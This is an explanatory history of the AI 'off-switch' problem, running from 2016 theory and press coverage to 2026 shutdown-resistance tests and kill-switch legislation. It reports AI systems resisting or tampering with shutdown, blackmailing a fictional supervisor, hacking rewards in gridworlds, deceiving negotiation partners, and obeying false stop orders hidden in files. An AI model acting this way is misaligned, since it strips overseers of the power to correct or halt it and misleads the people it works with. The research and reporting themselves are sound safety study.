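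Neth accepted that a machine like Rob is right to ignore answers it has good reason to doubt, if its starting beliefs are sensible. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. A machine might still defer in almost every case, but Neth answered that one failure could be irreversible and that people constantly send misleading signals about what they want.

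*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar starting point. In that version, the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from what she communicates, as a machine learning system would. If she is fully rational, it never disables the switch. If she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that real systems will usually behave as if their goals were settled, which would mean that they seldom meet the uncertainty condition. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argued that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on what a system can do, which fits the loss of value that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had calculated for robots with too much doubt.

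### How uncertainty became low self-esteem

The paper had been online for about half a year when reporters covered it in June 2017. New Scientist interviewed Hadfield-Menell, and technology sites published their own stories. In *Like Humans, Insecure Robots Are Easier to Control*, a story for Inverse, Templeton wrote that the study had come out the week before. Templeton also wrote that "highly confident robots learned to deactivate the switch" and that the experimenters could then no longer warn them off doing something stupid.

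The robot in the paper is the letter R in a table of payoffs, and the authors calculated its best move. The work involved no actual robots, experimenters or learning, but a sentence about robots that learned something reads like an observation of real machines. The paper shows what a perfectly rational agent would do under stated assumptions, which is not evidence that any existing machine does it. ZME Science called the work both an experiment and a mathematical model, while Gizmodo called it only a mathematical model.

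Two stories also reversed the order of play. Geere wrote in TechRadar's *Self-doubting robots could integrate more easily into society* that confident robots "turned themselves right back on" after a person had pressed the switch. BGR's *Messing with robots' self-confidence could prevent the AI apocalypse* (7 June 2017) described the same scene. Both stories described open defiance, but in the paper's game the robot moves first. If it bypasses the person, she never gets a turn to give an order, so it hasn't disobeyed one.

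The biggest change in the stories was that they made the robot doubt itself. In the paper, the robot is unsure what its action is worth to the person. A robot could know that it is excellent at removing newspapers and still not know whether its owner wants them gone. But ZME Science wrote of "a robot's sense of its own usefulness", and Gizmodo of the AI's "perception of its own utility". The reporters probably misunderstood the word "utility", which in decision theory measures how good an outcome is for someone but in everyday English means usefulness.

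Press coverage also described the robot in psychological terms. BGR proposed "built-in anxiety", and FinTech Futures ran the headline "How do you stop AI from taking over the world? Make it neurotic of course". Gizmodo imagined turning AI into a "spineless weenie that longs for our approval", and Templeton compared such machines to puppies. But an insecure person gives in to almost anyone, so a robot with low self-esteem would let the toddler stop the car. The robot in the paper defers only to people whose decisions give it useful information.

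The authors supplied some of this vocabulary. In their revised text of 16 June, they warn that an agent "overconfident in its utility evaluations" will be hard to correct and an "under-confident" one will be ineffective. They specified that the confidence was in utility evaluations, but the headlines left that out. ZME Science put "insecure" in quotation marks while paraphrasing Hadfield-Menell but did not make clear whose word it was.

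ZME Science also reported that a highly confident machine "would never allow" a person to switch it off. But the paper's first theorem implies that such a robot still waits for a rational person's decision. It stops waiting only when the person makes too many errors for its level of confidence, or when it has no doubt at all.

### The Facebook example

Many of these stories discuss Facebook, which the paper never mentions. The example came from Hadfield-Menell. Gizmodo, citing New Scientist, reported his view that the news feed showed what happens when a machine is overconfident, because it predicted clicks well but didn't account for the possibility that clicks were the wrong goal. ZME Science quoted him as saying that if Facebook had thought this way, "we might not have had such a problem with fake news".

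Facebook's news feed is a good example of a badly chosen goal. A system that treats clicks as a complete measure of what people want will keep serving whatever they click on, while one that treats clicks as imperfect evidence might be more careful. The feed is a poor example of the off-switch problem, though, because Facebook's engineers could change it or turn it off whenever they liked, and it could not stop them. It is also unclear who should have reviewed the feed's choices. A human referee for every doubtful post would be expensive, whereas asking a human is free in the model. The referee would also need to know what each reader really wanted, which is much harder than knowing whether to keep one's own newspapers.

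Reporters extended the example. Templeton wrote that the researchers thought their insight could prevent another failure like Microsoft's racist Twitter bot, and then described the reverse case. If someone kept telling a Facebook news bot to suppress accurate articles with a certain political slant, people might want the bot to ignore that person. Gizmodo added the example of a Google search for whether the Holocaust happened, which for a time had returned a white supremacist site as its top result.

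Reporters had an existing product to write about, so they had less need to refer to films than in 2016. Gizmodo opened with the fear that AI will turn against people, but said that the research could improve algorithms "even if they aren't out to murder us". Templeton didn't mention an uprising. BGR, which didn't mention Facebook, opened with a robot apocalypse.

### What the stories got right

Coverage of the off-switch game was sillier in tone than most of the 2016 stories, but it often reported the main trade-off correctly. FinTech Futures joked about neurosis but also explained that a machine with too much confidence might act on its own judgment, while one with too little would be less useful. Gizmodo reported that the study did not settle how much confidence is too much.

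Templeton, Gizmodo and ZME Science all used the example of the child in the self-driving car, so their readers learned that the researchers did not want machines to obey everyone. ZME Science explained it best, saying that a car should refuse to let a child take control on the school run but should stop when an adult passenger tells it to. Its writer also described a delirious patient ordering a robot nurse to shut down, a good example of a person with a high error rate.

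Templeton summarised the 2016 paper better than many of the stories at the time. Under the label "kill-switches", the article explained that designers need to keep a machine from taking certain things into account as it learns, such as a researcher's decision to turn it off. It then credited Google with finding that robots may avoid researchers who always deactivate them, which again presented a mathematical argument as something robots had done.

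None of these outlets mentioned that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch first and learn later, although the authors describe this in the last section of their paper. Geere came closest to reporting such a limit. The TechRadar story ends by quoting the authors' plan to "explore the impacts of model misspecification", but doesn't explain that this means a robot whose model of people is wrong, the problem Carey wrote about three months later.

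## Other stories of 2017: human feedback, safety tests and Facebook's bargaining bots

In June 2016, while newspapers were writing about kill switches, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to put the subject on a more ordinary footing. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They noted that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios with superintelligent machines. In their view nobody needed those scenarios to discuss accidents, and relying on them could make the discussion "unnecessarily speculative". Their main example was a robot that cleans an office, and they used it to illustrate five problems:

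- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** if it earns points for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision.
- **Oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
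- **Changed surroundings:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The obvious fixes tend to fail. For example, if the designer subtracts points for any change to the room, the robot won't break the vase, but it will also resist changes that other people make. The off-switch problem is mentioned only in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and called the list "commonly cited".

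Orseau and Armstrong had assumed a correct reward function, but three of these five problems arise because designers can't write one down or can't check it often enough. Three pieces of research from 2017 involved the same difficulty. Reporters presented all three as stories about AI taking over, though one of them, from Facebook, wasn't safety research.

### Teaching by comparison

Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function that would make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do a backflip. It worked, but the flip was clumsy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the formula with a person's judgement. Three processes run at the same time:

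1. The agent learns by trial and error, but its rewards come from a second program, the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. She can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the choices she has made so far.

The reward model scores each moment in a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that she prefers clip 1 is

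P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that she picks clip 1 is 73%. If she picks clip 2, training raises its score relative to clip 1's. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten is random, so the prediction never goes above 95%.

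The method needed little human work. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, and the agents did nearly as well as agents given the true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

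People had to keep giving feedback throughout training, though. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play indefinitely. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), described a robot hand that learned to fool its judges by moving between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

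In DeepMind's own announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were harsher about the failures than the paper was. They wrote that the method "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, including Breakout, where the paper reports some progress. But they also implied that someone without expertise could teach the robot to do backflips in as little as half an hour. In the paper, outside contractors judged most of the standard tasks, but the authors judged the backflips themselves.

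#### A robot apocalypse, and a plainer report

Wired's headline was about heading off the "robot apocalypse". In the article, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, a co-author of the paper, argued for studying "the relatively mundane things that go wrong" in existing systems. He called this "a lot saner" than talking about a problem "that we might have in 50 years". Axios kept the quotation in a short summary, which also fairly described how people rate the AI's performance.

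In *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, published at Inverse, Patel reassured readers directly below the headline that the apocalypse "won't be arriving just yet". The article gives a good example of a faulty reward function, a program that scored points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles. But Patel also wrote that conventional reinforcement learning had taken two hours to produce a clumsier backflip, compared with 45 minutes with human feedback. People had actually spent those two hours writing the reward function. The mistake hides the main advantage of using human feedback, which is that nobody has to write a reward function. The agent still needed about 70 hours of simulated practice.

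The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* did not mention an AI rebellion in its headline or text. It explained the clips, noted that feedback on harder tasks could be expensive, and quoted OpenAI's warning that the results are only as good as the judge's intuition. Amodei told the site that the results were limited to very simple environments, but said the method could suit hard-to-score tasks such as driving, writing or technical support.

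He was right about writing. Within six years the method, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, had become a standard way to train chat models such as ChatGPT, with people comparing two answers instead of two clips. Readers of The Register had some reason to expect this, but people who had read only that two companies were heading off a robot apocalypse did not. That headline suggested a defence against machines and left out what the researchers had found, which was a practical way to tell machines what to do. It had some basis, since Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of machines with the wrong objectives, but preventing that danger was the remote purpose of the work.

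### Small worlds with a hidden score

In November 2017, a DeepMind team that included Orseau published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tests for safety problems. Each test is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In most of the grids, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. A second score, which the agent never sees, measures whether it did what the researchers wanted. In four of the eight problems, the hidden score differs from the visible one, to imitate a designer who has left something out of the reward function.

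For example, one agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can water the plants or put a bucket over its head, which makes them all look watered. Another agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. The researchers compared this to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

The interruption grid is another warehouse. The direct route to the goal passes through a narrow corridor, where one cell has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the lengths of the two routes as 8 and 12 steps, and the rest is arithmetic:

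| Route | Score without interruption | Score with interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the corridor | 50 − 8 = 42 | −100 | −29 |
| By way of the button | 50 − 12 = 38 | cannot happen | 38 |

An agent that maximises its reward therefore presses the button. The hidden score counts only the episodes without an interruption. By that measure, the agent should go straight to the goal, which scores 42, rather than press the button, which scores 38.

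Leike and colleagues trained two recent learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored both the button and the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts this difference, because Rainbow descends from Q-learning, whereas A2C, like Sarsa, learns from its own behaviour. But the researchers had to change Rainbow's code slightly so that when the agent chose to go left and the interruption held it in place, the program recorded the forced action instead of the chosen one. Otherwise, it would have learned that going left often leads nowhere.

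Rainbow's indifference hurt its performance in a different grid, where drinking a flask of whisky earns 5 points but makes the agent act at random nine times in ten. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of each position as if it would play perfectly from then on. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's learning rule walked around the flask.

By the end of 2017 a learning program had disabled its own off switch in an experiment. Of all the research in these years, this very small result comes closest to what the kill switch headlines described. A2C had found by trial and error, without understanding what the button was for, that it scored more when it stepped on that cell, which the researchers had put there for it to find. The researchers wrote that such failures were "to be expected", because neither program had any mechanism for avoiding them.

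Fortune covered the tests in December but did not report this result or any other. The headline of Meyer's (2017) *Alphabet’s DeepMind Is Using Games* ended with the words "Break Free and Kill Us All", but the article began more calmly, reporting that DeepMind wanted to know whether AIs can learn to cheat. Meyer then wrote that the research mattered because many people, "such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", feared that AI could turn on humanity. The article added that plenty of others thought such fears overblown, then listed three of the problems and explained why a little human feedback might help.

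The link to famous people came partly from the paper itself. Leike and colleagues opened by noting that "numerous public figures" had called for safety research, and cited Hawking, though not Musk. They also wrote that they had chosen the tests with very powerful future agents in mind. The headline writer added "break free", since no agent can leave the grid and none of the tests measures escape.

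Researchers were still using the grids in 2026, long after the news story had faded. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on them, presenting each grid as text without describing the goal or the rewards. The 2026 work on danger signals also turned five of the grids into office tasks, such as moving a database.

### Bots that bargain over hats

Facebook's researchers wanted to teach programs to negotiate. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two programs divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each program had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had them practise with a reward for good deals.

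The programs drifted away from English when both kept learning from this reward, because it depended only on the deal. The researchers therefore let one program learn while the other stayed fixed, and mixed in more training on the human conversations. They mention the problem only briefly in their paper, writing that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language".

Lewis and colleagues gave much more space to how well the programs bargained. The best one, which simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing its next message, scored 4.6 points on average against 4.2 for its human opponents. But it held out so persistently that 43% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal, compared with 24% for the simple imitator. It also learned to mislead. In one conversation, only the two hats were worth anything to it, but it first demanded the books as well. It then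 gave up the books as a concession and got both hats and all 10 points.

Early reports mentioned the bots' deception. AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) reported on 14 June that the bots could be "sneaky", and IBTimes UK's *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans* had a headline that ended "and then it started to lie". The bots' garbled English became the bigger story, although a program that learns to deceive people because deception works is a more serious matter for safety research.

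### How "they stopped it" became a panic

The most quotable phrase came from Facebook itself. The paper mentioned "divergence from human language", and the company's announcement on 14 June added that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". The Atlantic's Adrienne LaFrance noticed what she called a "buried line" in the report, and Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) recommended her article to readers of poetry. On 14 July, Fast Company's design site, Co.Design, printed some of the dialogue, including the line "I can can I I everything else". Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) quoted "Then they stopped it", the Co.Design article's short account of what the researchers did next.

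The day after the Co.Design story, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called such talk "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017), a timeline by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traces how the story then spread. On 29 July the website Inquisitr compared the dialogue to Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that Facebook had shut the system down because "things got out of hand", and that this came days after the quarrel. Facebook had published the research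 almost six weeks before the quarrel.

By 1 August the story was all over the British press, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). The Mirror's headline quoted an expert's warning that "robot intelligence is dangerous". The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", as Kahn recalled in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026). In Australia, Seven News called the incident an "artificial intelligence emergency".

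Many of the articles were milder than their headlines. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) and PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* both gave the researchers' ordinary reason for the shutdown, as the original Co.Design story had.

| Outlet | What the headline has Facebook or the bots doing | Reason in the article |
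|---|---|---|
| Co.Design | AI "inventing languages"; asks "Should we stop it?" | Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people |
| The Independent | Robots "shut down" after talking in their own language | The same; an added note says nobody was afraid |
| PC Gamer | Facebook "kills" the AI | Partly that Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people |
| Gadgets 360 | Facebook "shuts down" the system | "Things got out of hand" |

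The Independent's editors amended the article to stress that the programs had simply not been doing the work required, but left "shut down" in the headline.

#### The correction

Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, responded to the stories in a Facebook post on 31 July. He called some of the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to Netimperative, and pointed out that researchers had spent decades studying programs that invent languages. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Both men argued that if changing an experiment's settings counted as "shutting down AI", every AI researcher did it whenever they stopped a job on a computer.

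The words "shut down" are partly true, though. Lewis also told Snopes that "we stopped those experiments". Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design story, told BOOM that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots, which probably meant shutting them down for a moment. He added that "literalism is difficult" here. Facebook's team stopped some runs because the programs were no use for talking to people, but newspapers wrongly reported, or let readers assume, that the team acted out of fear.

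Some of the debunkers made mistakes too. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017), a Gizmodo correction, got the motive right but followed Co.Design in calling the system a "generative adversarial network". That is a different technique, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. The BBC's article, which the Ghanaian radio station Citi 97.3 FM reposted as *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017), said that the bots "were programmed to experiment with language", although the researchers had taken steps to keep them speaking English.

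The debunkers also disagreed about what the bots' messages were. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) dismissed them as nonsense from a software bug. Batra described a shorthand in which saying "the" five times could mean wanting five copies of an item. Zachary Lipton told The Register that the programs were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles", but that corporate laboratories promoted their results in a way most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming. Facebook's own announcement partly supports him, since it credited the bots with the ability to "think intelligently about what to say".

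#### The same plot

The panic version of the Facebook story has the same plot as the kill switch stories, in which a machine does something its makers don't understand and they switch it off in time. *If software is narrative*, a study of the early chatbot ELIZA and the competing stories about it, opens with the Facebook episode. The episode doesn't illustrate the off-switch problem, because the bots could only send messages about hats and balls, they had no representation of a switch, and the researchers stopped them without difficulty.

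The Facebook episode does illustrate a different safety problem. The researchers wanted good deals in English but at first rewarded only good deals, so the programs stopped using English. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" breaks a vase for the same reason. Batra came close to making this point when he wrote in his post that agents "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". A reporter could have built an accurate and mildly worrying story on that sentence.

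Headlines warned of a secret AI language again in early 2026, after some bots on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI bots may post, appeared to ask for private channels that people couldn't read. Kahn reported that a researcher had traced two of the most widely shared screenshots to people marketing AI messaging apps, and found that a third showed a post that did not exist. Unlike Facebook's bots, these were language models trained mostly on human writing, and they were no longer learning. "At this point, we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," Batra told Kahn, explaining that the models' training text no doubt included news coverage of his own experiment.

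## Whether later events bore the headlines out

The kill switch headlines of 2016 described a danger, a machine that resists being turned off, and a remedy, a device that would stop it anyway. For years, researchers could look for this resistance only in toy worlds such as DeepMind's grids. In 2025 and 2026 they found something like it in tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Meanwhile, politicians and companies used "kill switch" to name their own measures, most of which have little to do with what Orseau and Armstrong studied.

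### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known tests. Thorstad describes the version that Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues published in 2026. They gave thirteen language models maths problems one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that its next request for a problem would shut it down. If it still answered later problems, the researchers counted this as shutdown resistance, meaning that the model had acted to avoid or delay its shutdown.

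The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to accept it. When the researchers did tell them, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to comply even at the expense of its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% once the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

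A headline writer could therefore choose almost any figure from 0% to 95% and be accurate.

### The reply from Google DeepMind

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), both at Google DeepMind, rebuilt the test to find out why models behaved like this. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they reported on five versions, each run 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
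|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of a shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the problems, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you and we will wipe you | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the notice comes after the last answer) | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The 7% in the first row can't be compared directly with Palisade's similar figures, because Palisade counted only successful attempts to stay on, while the DeepMind team counted any delay as a failure, even if the model looked around briefly and then complied.

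Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the user had given the model two conflicting orders, to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which took priority. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or at least save its progress. In a third of the failed runs without a warning, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was a trick and not part of the real challenge. With a warning, Gemini failed much less often, but the same doubt appeared in 89% of the failures.

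A reader objected in the comments that the instructions had not been very ambiguous. The reader compared the test to a maths quiz where the organiser has told you to let go of your pen if anyone comes to take it, and asked whether you would hide the pen. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the test was more like an escape room. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, many players will assume that the puzzle is to get around this.

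The fourth row of the table is the strongest evidence against a wish to survive, since a model with such a wish should resist most when people plan to wipe it. Palisade's researchers also thought that a drive to complete the task explained much of the behaviour, and they had not claimed to find a wish to survive.

The perfect scores call for some caution, because a model that failed in 0.3% of cases would still get through 1,000 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording, it did work less well than their own. The results are reassuring about the models' motives but less so about their reliability, because few users will try several wordings a thousand times each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda called the problem one of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model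 intends any harm.

### Does a reason to finish the job count?

The longest argument under the DeepMind post was about what the theory had predicted. One reader pointed out that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, which was Omohundro's and Bostrom's point. A firm instruction can outweigh that reasoning in one case without removing it, and no instructions can list every other unwanted step.

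One of the researchers replied that a model may resist being shut down for two different reasons. Shutdown may interrupt a task it has been given, or training may have left it with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the tests gave evidence only of the first. The reader answered that the first was enough to worry about. If a model works out afresh in every session that staying on would help, it will keep resisting without any lasting wish to survive.

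They agreed on what their disagreement was. The researcher thought that if people can set a model's goals and limits in plain language and the model obeys, the worst outcomes become fairly easy to avoid. The reader expected such instructions to become less effective as companies train models on longer tasks.

The results fit the rule that a machine gains by disabling its off switch when its expected loss from a shutdown, *pV*, is greater than *c*, its loss from preventing one. When the notice came after the last answer, the model had nothing left to lose, so *V* was zero, and all three models complied every time. An order that ranks shutdown above the task raises *c*, because resisting now means failing at something the user cares about more. But a model that merely tried to guess what the user wanted would produce the same pattern, so these tests can't distinguish the two explanations.

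An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits the rule less well. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where a supervisor planned to shut them down, and Claude 4 responded with blackmail. Another commenter under the DeepMind post quoted a description of a variant in which the models had no explicit goal and their replacement would have shared their priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Lynch's team suspected a mixture of desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

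Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this is much evidence of catastrophic risk. Palisade studied one task, in which no serious harm was possible, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction to comply came from Grok 4. He also argues that a request can change a preference. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once people ask it to, partly because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Grok 4 does not fit this argument well, since it carried on in 72% of runs even though the researchers asked it to comply.

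### The results of autumn 2026

The newest tests address two weaknesses of the earlier ones, which used only a few artificial scenarios and which models could often recognise as tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off a recording of an AI agent working on a programming job, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. The model can ask to have the request's digital signature checked to confirm whether it came from the real operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 recordings, six kinds of request and ten places to insert each one.

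The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% of tests that used recordings of real developers at work. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one of the benchmarks. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Not all of these failures were resistance. On one benchmark, the models gave no reason for more than half of them. Some models misread the request. When told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' recordings, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. Other failures are harder to excuse. In about a quarter of the failures in those recordings, the model put its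 task first, and in 61% of the failures, it had already checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine.

The signature made a large difference. In earlier runs without it, Qwen's rate on the same benchmark was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23% instead of zero. But a model that obeys every unsigned request will also obey false ones. When the researchers hid false stop orders in files that the models read while working, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Orseau and Armstrong had suggested a digitally signed message for much the same reason.

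To check whether the tests were recognisable, Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to rate from 0 to 1 how likely each conversation was to be a test. The benchmark conversations scored about 0.95 or higher. The developers' recordings scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use.

A more serious limit is that these tests begin when the request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The models also had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with, which may explain a much higher figure from November. According to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), the Beijing organisation Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro tampered with its shutdown mechanism in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails. The same model's highest rate in the signed tests was 8.5%.

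Faisal's full headline gives the figure as 40% "of Safety Tests", which is wrong because the audit also covered subjects such as cyberattacks and biological risks. The article itself includes the missing qualifications and adds that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use.

Evidence from ordinary use is rare. In early October, OpenAI described several odd incidents inside the company, and 凤凰网 reported them in China under the headline *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* ("Told it would be shut down, OpenAI internal model considered restarting itself", 2026). The model was working as a researcher's assistant when it learned from a staff chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but decided against it. Instead, it left handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new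 system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned but thought a model's preparations for a shutdown could make other incidents worse. The headline is accurate but omits that the model decided against the restart.

### How close this comes to the research of 2016

The warehouse robot in Orseau and Armstrong's paper needs many shutdowns before it learns to stay indoors, and it never represents the switch itself. The language models learned nothing between runs, but some acted to avoid a shutdown after reading about it, often for the first time in that session. The repair to Sarsa would not help here, because it changes how an agent learns from past interruptions, and these models were not learning from any.

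They behave more like the machine in Omohundro's argument, or the agent in Orseau's email to Business Insider, than like anything in the theorems. Reward still plays a part, since companies use reinforcement learning to make language models good at completing tasks, and both sides of the argument under the DeepMind post thought that this training makes the models pursue goals more persistently. But the models receive that reward during training, well before anyone mentions a shutdown.

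The danger in the headlines has therefore proved real in a limited form. Some models act to avoid being shut down, mostly in tests and far less often when the instructions are clear. Nothing in these results resembles an uprising. Russell's account has held up better than the newspapers', since he expected a machine to resist shutdown simply because it had a task to finish.

### "Kill switch" as a policy term

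Legislators were using the phrase by February 2017, when a European Parliament resolution on robotics called for "opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves. Some news reports called this a kill switch, although the companies had not promised to build a shutdown device. SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting a model's training and every copy under their control. Both supporters and opponents called this a kill switch. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

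In an interview that Fox Business broadcast in April 2026, the interviewer asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch. "There should be," he replied. The next day, the Future of Life Institute published *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), whose title describes his answer as support for a kill switch, although he could equally have meant safeguards. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, called for an off switch in the hardware, comparing it to the technology that lets people shut down a lost iPhone remotely. He said the institute had already built a prototype.

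#### Washington and California

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, gives the phrase a fairly exact meaning. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to do four things:

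- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use;
- shut the model down.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The list of incidents includes "sabotage of, or interference with" a lawful instruction to shut down. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so results like Palisade's would not count.

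The sponsors described the shutdown power more broadly than the bill does. Rep. Ted Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Secretary may order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill allows this only after an incident has occurred.

The subject became much more prominent in September, largely because of people at the AI companies in California. In the Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall recounts that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that AI progress needed to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Within days Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, suggested mandatory kill switches.

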